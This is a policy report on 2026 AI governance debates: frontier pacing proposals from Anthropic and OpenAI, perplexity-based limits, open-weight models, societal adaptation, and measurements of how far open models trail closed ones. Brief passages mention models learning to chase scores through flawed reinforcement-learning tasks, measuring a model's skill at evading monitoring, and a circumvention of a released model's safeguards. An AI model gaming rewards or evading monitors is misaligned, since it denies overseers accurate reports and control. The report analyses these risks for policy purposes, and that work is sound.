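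| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does or has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before training, internal use and release; report serious incidents publicly | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Let government or licensed testers examine models; regulators could block dangerous ones | Tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent experts employee-like access | Six METR researchers |
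| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety thresholds before advancing capabilities further | Has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

The waiting period limits how often one generation of models can help build the next. Even if development took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14 days about 26. None of these waits limits how much better each generation is, and a company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

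Anthropic's six-week training delay is also modest. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a large difference. The company moved the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January and reassigned dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. UA.News reported that smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

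Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that the first two principles would restrain an uncooperative company, which could meet the legal requirements with a risk report that revealed little.

### OpenAI's limits on superhuman ability

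A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

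This plan is less complete than Amodei's. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on standards shared between companies, whereas Amodei wants the government to enforce the rules.

They suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a three-word sequence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so it is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity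 of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tests its models on company code that it keeps out of their training data. Log-perplexity on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, even though the drop seems small, and nobody had known in advance that this would happen at that level. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's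 written reasoning.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a training compute threshold, because it may capture gains from more efficient training methods. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A law that applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered them.

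Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss from pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results, such as solving a problem or writing code that works. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reported the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

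| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse although the model was just as capable. And if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase a score in ways its developers never intended. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up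 AI research.

These objections are convincing against a limit that uses perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose such a limit. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses advances made outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies that use different data. Still, a developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop early, which Kaplan's alternatives don't allow because they test a finished model.

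### What pacing leads to

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes pacing as moderating when a capability appears. Even if pacing worked as intended, frontier capabilities would keep advancing and the world would still have to adapt to them, though it would start later and perhaps with safer systems.

Pacing does not necessarily give societies longer to prepare for each capability. Suppose the leading companies could build a model with a dangerous ability in January, and open-weight developers would match it in September. If the leaders wait until July and the open-weight developers keep to their schedule, the adaptation buffer shrinks from eight months to two. The ability still becomes widely available in September, but defenders have less time to use it first. Some followers would probably slow down too, because they distill the leaders' models. Pacing preserves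 the buffer only if followers slow down as much as leaders, and lengthens it only if they slow down more.

A paced frontier could also come to a complete stop. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would wait at a limit until they could monitor their models well enough to go on, and if they never could, the halt would be permanent. The MIRI treaty works on the same principle, but its limit is below the existing frontier and MIRI expects a much longer wait. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know.

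Competition could end pacing before either of these things happened. Before the 2026 debate, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that each company set its own speed limit, with an exception if the limit would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception might keep the most careful company from losing its place at the frontier, but one reckless company could then release all the others from their limits. Voluntary pacing therefore does poorly on the test of incentives, which is a strong reason to prefer a law.

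### Whether pacing favours the leading companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the leading company should set the pace for the whole industry. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay and had reportedly filed to do so days before the June paper, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted. Companies under pressure have policed themselves badly before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max as it tried to catch up with Airbus.

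The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company that sincerely wanted to slow the frontier would stop using its best model for AI research and let everyone else use it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard does not want a slowdown, but thinks Anthropic's approach increases its power over others. His alternative would reduce that power but might not slow the frontier, since a rival could use that model to build a better one.

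Amodei answers that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, so the rules should be law. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would probably bring more of its own models under the rules. These positions are a good reply to the charge that the industry wants to police itself, but a weaker reply to the worry about power, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leaders ahead, and rich companies can most easily afford audits and delays.

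### Open-weight models

Most of these proposals assume that a developer keeps control of its model. A company can wait 60 days before using a new model for research, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can use them that way immediately. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept a shared perplexity limit.

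Amodei's proposed law could apply to open-weight models before their release, since it would require a risk assessment before training and let regulators block a dangerous model. That would work for American developers, but the best open-weight models come from China. Amodei would try to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips and their use of distillation, which might delay their models but would not make them safer.

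A supporter of pacing can reply that open-weight models trail the frontier, so new dangers will appear first at a few companies that keep their models closed. This is a reasonable answer for loss of control, if safety researchers use the extra time to find methods that others can copy. It is less persuasive for misuse, because an older model may be good enough for a terrorist.

### Antitrust law

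American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models might count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss limits on the rate of progress. Critics could fairly worry that companies would also use the waiver as cover to protect their profits, so its scope would matter a great deal. A law that set the limits would largely avoid this problem because the companies would not need a private agreement. Kaplan says each company could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which is legally safer than a joint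 promise. But if the companies discussed the limits first, a court might still ask whether they had made an agreement.

### Whether pacing is enough

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by repeating his call for a ban.

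Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that developers can build it safely. As Mowshowitz observes, the first reason counts against pausing alone but not against a pause that includes China, and Amodei has not said whether he would want such a pause. His position is also somewhat at odds with the June paper, in which Anthropic expected to join a temporary pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

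Even Amodei's smaller target, a delay of a year or two, may need China's cooperation. By the 2025 estimate, the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept up theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up after a year, with the frontier six months behind where it would otherwise have been. A complete American stop would gain the same six months over a shorter period. To gain a year or two without an agreement, the United States would need a lead that long, and Amodei is relying on chip controls to provide it.

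## The case for letting capabilities spread and adapting to them

The MIRI treaty and Amodei's plan both rely on controlling what developers build and release. Other analysts think such controls can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities to everyone, and some would prefer not to delay it. They disagree with one another more than their critics tend to notice. Many technology companies hold that the spread of AI is desirable in itself. Toner thinks the spread of any given ability is unavoidable but worth delaying. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience is better policy than restricting access. A government could accept one of these views and reject the others. For example, it might regret that an ability is spreading and still spend its money on hospital backups instead of on licensing laboratories.

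### Why many companies want capabilities to spread

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had been signed by 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). When the letter came out, American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and that Google and OpenAI joined later, although they sell mostly closed models.

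The signatories want startups, universities and public bodies to build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect open weights to increase competition among chipmakers, cloud providers and application developers as well as model developers. They also want customers to control their own data and models, so that no supplier can lock them in.

Events in June strengthened the argument about control. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 9 June it released Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. Three days later the White House learned of a way around those safeguards and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it withdrew both models, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos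 Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). An organisation that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could have worked through those weeks without interruption. That gives foreign governments in particular a reason to prefer open models, even when those models are somewhat less capable.

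On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. The Hugging Face intrusion gives them some support. When the company tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The episode shows that defenders need a model that will help with such analysis, but not that everyone needs one, because a closed developer could have given verified defenders a version that did not refuse.

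*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) adds that a developer can withdraw a closed model only from its own customers. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He thinks the attackers who worry Amodei were never customers, and that most developers of the strongest open models are outside Washington's reach. His point is fair for attackers who already have a good enough model, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish a model more dangerous than any they can already download.

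The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms. That standard does not suit published weights, because nobody can recall them, and they would already have spread widely by the time a government had proof of harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle course. Developers would publish the weights of an advanced model only with credible evidence that they could manage its risks, while governments would invest in preparedness.

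Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Each side has a commercial interest in its position, since Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic sells access to models it keeps closed. Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, which fits this pattern less well.

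### The adaptation buffer

Toner's case rests on the falling cost of achieving any given AI capability, not on whether openness is good. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments therefore cannot permanently prevent capabilities from spreading, but they can delay it, and she thinks the time gained is valuable.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic about control and calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from criminals unwinnable. He wrote after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was speeding up attacks. He wants governments to secure their systems for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. Toner expects much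 the same world but is more concerned with when it arrives.

The adaptation buffer opens when defenders can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do. That may happen before any model has the full ability, if tests of existing models strongly suggest that one soon will. In April 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The buffer usually closes when an open-weight developer matches the ability. It can also close suddenly if thieves publish a closed model's weights, or if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

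Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping frontier models private and releasing open equivalents only after months or years. They can also forecast dangerous abilities sooner, which is why Toner approves of trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Suppose a closed model gains an ability in September and an open model matches it the following May. Defenders who first hear of the ability in September have eight months to prepare. If a trial in June had predicted it, they would have eleven months, and delaying the open model by three months would give them fourteen. Better forecasting should be less controversial than delay because it does not require anyone to withhold a model.

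Toner proposes that governments use the buffer to teach operators of critical infrastructure what AI-driven attacks will look like and help them change their security practices. Developers would build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. In biology, she favors investing in treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in ways to produce them quickly. She offers these ideas as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

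The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for Mythos, because companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could use a private version to find and repair flaws in their own software. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer. Amodei expects defence against a weaponised pandemic virus to take several years even in the best case. If the buffer lasts one year and the defence takes three, a government has to start two years before the buffer begins, when it cannot be sure what it is preparing for. Toner's strategy therefore looks much stronger for software than for biology, unless governments build biological defences continuously instead of waiting for each new model.

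### How adaptation reduces harm

Toner explains when to adapt, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how. In its framework, someone develops a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use causes an initial harm, such as a break-in to a computer system, which leads to wider effects such as deaths or economic losses. Training limits and release rules act on the first two steps, development and spread, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the later ones.

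After a capability spreads, a society can still avoid harmful use by making it more difficult or punishing it. It can also defend against harmful use, so that an attempt does not cause the initial harm. If an attempt succeeds, it can remedy the damage.

These measures multiply one another's effects. In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 20% succeed and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedies halve the cost of each success, the total falls to $25 million. Real measures combine less neatly, because attackers may move from a well-defended target to a weaker one and compensation cannot reverse deaths.

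*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language account of the framework, uses road safety as its historical parallel. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. The parallel shows that a society can make a dangerous technology safer without taking it away from most people. It is less reassuring about how quickly a society can do so, because deaths had been rising for much of the century before they fell.

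Adapting to AI means continually choosing and revising measures. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses the risks, finds and compares possible responses, carries out the best ones, and checks whether they work. AI will have changed by the time the society finishes, so it has to start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going.

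### A worked example: attacks on hospitals

In 2017 a worm, a malicious program that copies itself between computers, disrupted hospitals across England. It hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Suppose a new AI model would let a small criminal gang write programs like that one.

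The cycle starts when a government testing body finds the ability before the model is released and warns the health ministry. The ministry asks hospitals which of their machines run outdated software. Taxpayers fund this work, though the government could charge the developer for the tests.

Next, the ministry and the national cybersecurity agency compare responses, again at public expense. Replacing every old scanner might cost more than the health service can afford. Putting scanners on a separate network from patient records might provide much of the protection for far less.

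Hospitals, suppliers and the police then carry out the chosen measures. The table shows one plausible way to divide the work in a country with tax-funded hospitals.

| Aim | Measure | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Trace and prosecute gangs across borders | Police and prosecutors in several countries | Taxpayers |
| Defend | Use AI to find flaws in hospital software, then repair them | Software suppliers and hospital technicians | Suppliers for writing repairs, the health budget for installing them |
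| Defend | Pass on warnings as soon as one hospital detects an attack | National cybersecurity agency | Taxpayers |
| Remedy | Keep offline copies of records and practise working without computers | Hospitals | Health budget |
| Remedy | Compensate patients and clinics for their losses | Insurers or a public fund | Hospitals through premiums, or taxpayers |

Finally, the ministry checks the results, perhaps by timing how long each hospital takes to restore its records in a drill. If the plan allows two days and a hospital takes ten, the ministry has to look for a better response.

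Taxpayers and hospitals would bear most of these costs, while the developer whose model raised the risk would pay very little. Bernardi and colleagues call on governments, philanthropists and private companies to fund adaptation, but do not specify how much each should pay. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) offers a reason to charge developers, since the more widely a company's products spread, the more of society they expose to their risks. A government could impose a levy on those grounds, but it would have trouble collecting from a foreign developer that gives its weights away.

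### Why Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle

A restriction on access can work well for years and then fail all at once. In the example of the 100 attacks, a rule that kept the necessary model from seven of every eight attackers would also reduce losses from $200 million to $25 million. If someone then leaked the model, losses would return to $200 million. If a society relied on the three adaptation measures instead and one failed, losses would rise only to $50 million.

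In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan called non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be greater in a society that had neglected its other defences. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by the Institute, lists other ways restrictions could fail: someone might leak a model's weights, methods of aligning models might stop working, or an adversary might learn to train its own models.

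Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear bombs. Scher and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, an argument that is more convincing for frontier training than for older capabilities.

Restrictions can also create vulnerabilities. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, many applications will rely on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it across the applications that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. Restrictions would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access that safety work requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that strict enforcement would infringe on liberty because it would involve licensing and control of research.

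Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred model is the response to early internet attacks. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, automated their testing and installed repairs more efficiently, rather than trying to keep people off the internet. These defences helped regardless of who was attacking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

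These arguments are persuasive against relying on restrictions alone, but weaker against combining restrictions with other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access for a short time may help defenders prepare, which in practice puts their position close to Toner's. Their argument is also strongest when a society can survive the attacks that its defences fail to stop. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before any remedy took effect, so even restrictions that could easily fail might be worth having.

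Kapoor and Narayanan consider the possibility that they are wrong about where AI is heading. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help whether or not they are right. Open releases and wide access to AI for defence would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while preparing to change course. For open-weight models, changing course could only prevent new releases.

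### What lasting adaptation requires

Adapting for decades, rather than preparing for one model, requires institutions that keep working between crises. The first requirement is early warning. Bernardi and colleagues want reports of large training runs, tests before release, figures on how people use the model, and accounts of what goes wrong. Much of this information has to come from developers, who may not want to share it. After the June ban, Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who found dangerous biological abilities in a new model might hesitate to tell the government unless compelled to.

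Warnings are of little use to defenders who lack the tools to act on them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute also had access, and the European Union later received an offer. Chatham House noted in June that the rest of the world had been left out, so most governments and central banks could become dependent on American companies for their security. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that lacking access to Mythos made it even more important to act. Larger banks have been warning smaller ones about what they discovered, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). This helps to some extent, but the larger banks' findings will not reveal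 flaws in software that only a smaller bank uses.

Anthropic reported in May that Glasswing's partner companies had found more than ten thousand flaws in their own software, but it did not publish the underlying data. Aspen Digital concludes that finding flaws is no longer the constraint. It is harder to confirm that the flaws are real, find enough people to maintain the software and get the repairs installed, so a hospital with two technicians gains little from a list of a thousand flaws.

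That makes steady funding important, and so far it has been modest. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million. By comparison, backers of the Stargate data-centre project have pledged $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will support. The Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center. Climate policy shows that adaptation can receive a larger share of funding. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

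Money achieves little without competent institutions to spend it, and governments have trouble judging their own competence. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring each country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its longer-term capacity to adapt. Their suggested indicators include how quickly organisations install fixes, the size of medical stockpiles and tax revenue as a share of the economy. They tried the method on Australia and found a useful index for biological threats, but no cybersecurity index with enough detail to use. Without an agreed standard, they could not easily say whether Australia was resilient enough. Many other governments would find the exercise harder because they publish less data than Australia.

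### Countries with weak institutions

A published model becomes available in every country on the same day, but defences reach some countries later than others. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* reports that disclosed cyber incidents grew by an average of 21% a year worldwide over the past decade, and by 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean, the fastest-growing region. Over ten years, those rates multiply the number of incidents by about seven worldwide and about nine in the region. The comparison is rough because it counts only disclosed incidents.

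The damage from an attack also depends on how well the affected country can handle it. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore a power grid, and one with poor sanitation and few clinics will struggle to contain an outbreak. A weak government may not know which of its systems are exposed. A developer that released a model because the United States or Europe was ready for it could therefore cause serious harm elsewhere.

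Some defences are easy to share, such as a software patch or a procedure for screening DNA orders. A poor country may be able to buy others from foreign companies, but it would then depend on those companies. Hospitals, trained officials and public trust in institutions are much harder to import. Chatham House recommends that middle powers share information about threats and set up response teams that can work across borders. These teams could also help poorer countries, though they would not replace a missing health service.

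It is unclear whether open models are good or bad for these countries overall. The Stimson Center points out that many of them are embracing open models, which are often cheaper than closed ones and easier to adapt to local needs. They could gain a great deal from open models but may also be the least able to withstand their misuse. Richer countries have a selfish reason to help them, since a disease outbreak or a computer worm can cross borders.

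### Why governments have not made these investments

Kapoor and Narayanan raise an objection to their own argument, that governments might be expected to have built more resilience already if it is so useful. They answer that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US government has become bad at. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get information to thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made all this slow. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company quickly and alone, and many people find it morally satisfying that the burden falls on the company that created the risk.

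Supporters of adaptation still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, because governments will need it for every later technology. Their argument convincingly explains the lack of investment, but gives little reason to expect that investment to come. Supporters of restraint can also reply that although a treaty needs competent government too, it might need only a few very good inspectorates, while adaptation needs thousands of adequate organisations.

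*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national AI strategy, which could appeal to governments that care more about rivalry than about safety.

Kapoor and Narayanan warned in May that policymakers who failed to invest would be forced into more drastic and less effective measures. The White House imposed its ban on Mythos and Fable the following month. A single short ban is weak evidence for that warning, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect the same pattern to recur if governments do not prepare evaluations and defences, because security agencies will be able to persuade political leaders that a crackdown is their only choice. Neglecting adaptation could therefore lead to sudden restrictions without the inspections or agreed conditions that supporters of a halt or of pacing want.

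## How fast capabilities spread

Governments need to know how fast capabilities spread and become cheaper to build, either to restrict dangerous ones or to adapt to them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the months between the two releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Between January and May, the best open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, compared with three months in Epoch's October 2025 measurement. The 90% confidence interval for the gap in points is 7 to 11, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI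 Gap*.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert and estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 0.8). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation deserves little trust, because Epoch found the gap growing slightly. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the work as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

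In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far leading open models trail the frontier at hacking. It used 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had mostly found lags of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 in October and put the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight models*).

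The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in May. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, to be similar to an American model released about eight months earlier. CAISI uses a method from educational testing in which a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek's model scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, so a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in reliability.

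CAISI repeated the exercise in July. GLM-5.2 matched a December model overall and a February model on hacking, according to CAISI (2026).

| Measurement in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, with some private tests | 8 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking skills and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
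| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 overall and on hacking | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were not public, so developers could not easily train for them.

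Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, ranked above the leading American models for building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes gave it a test more relevant to security, which was to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

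The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark of defensive security work. On the benchmark's first stage, the median open model had led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43, but under the new metric it trailed by 0.63 to 0.70. The best open and closed models were within 0.04 of each other at every stage.

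A short lag also doesn't mean that an open model is close to the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the leading closed model scored 60. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a test of how many known issues a model can find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, while GLM-5.3 found 51.5%, close to the next-best closed model's 54.1%. Of the 47 serious issues, GPT-6 Astra found 45 and GLM-5.3 found 42. On this test, defenders with access to the single best model would have a real advantage, though a smaller one on the serious issues, which matter most.

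The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open models against a fixed index, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most trailed closed models by two to six months at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but a closed model had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are for most of the year.

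The gap between open and closed models narrowed, then partly reopened. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and were almost level with open ones in February 2025. Their lead then grew to 3.3 points as closed developers improved their reasoning models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that, on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model after 11 months. Overall, the evidence suggests that open models lag by about four months in general ability and by six to eight months on difficult work that developers have not specifically trained them for.

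### Chinese models and computing power

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so most of these figures also describe the gap between the United States and China. The two gaps are not identical, because some open models are American. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was 175 days behind when it appeared in December, a longer lag than Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

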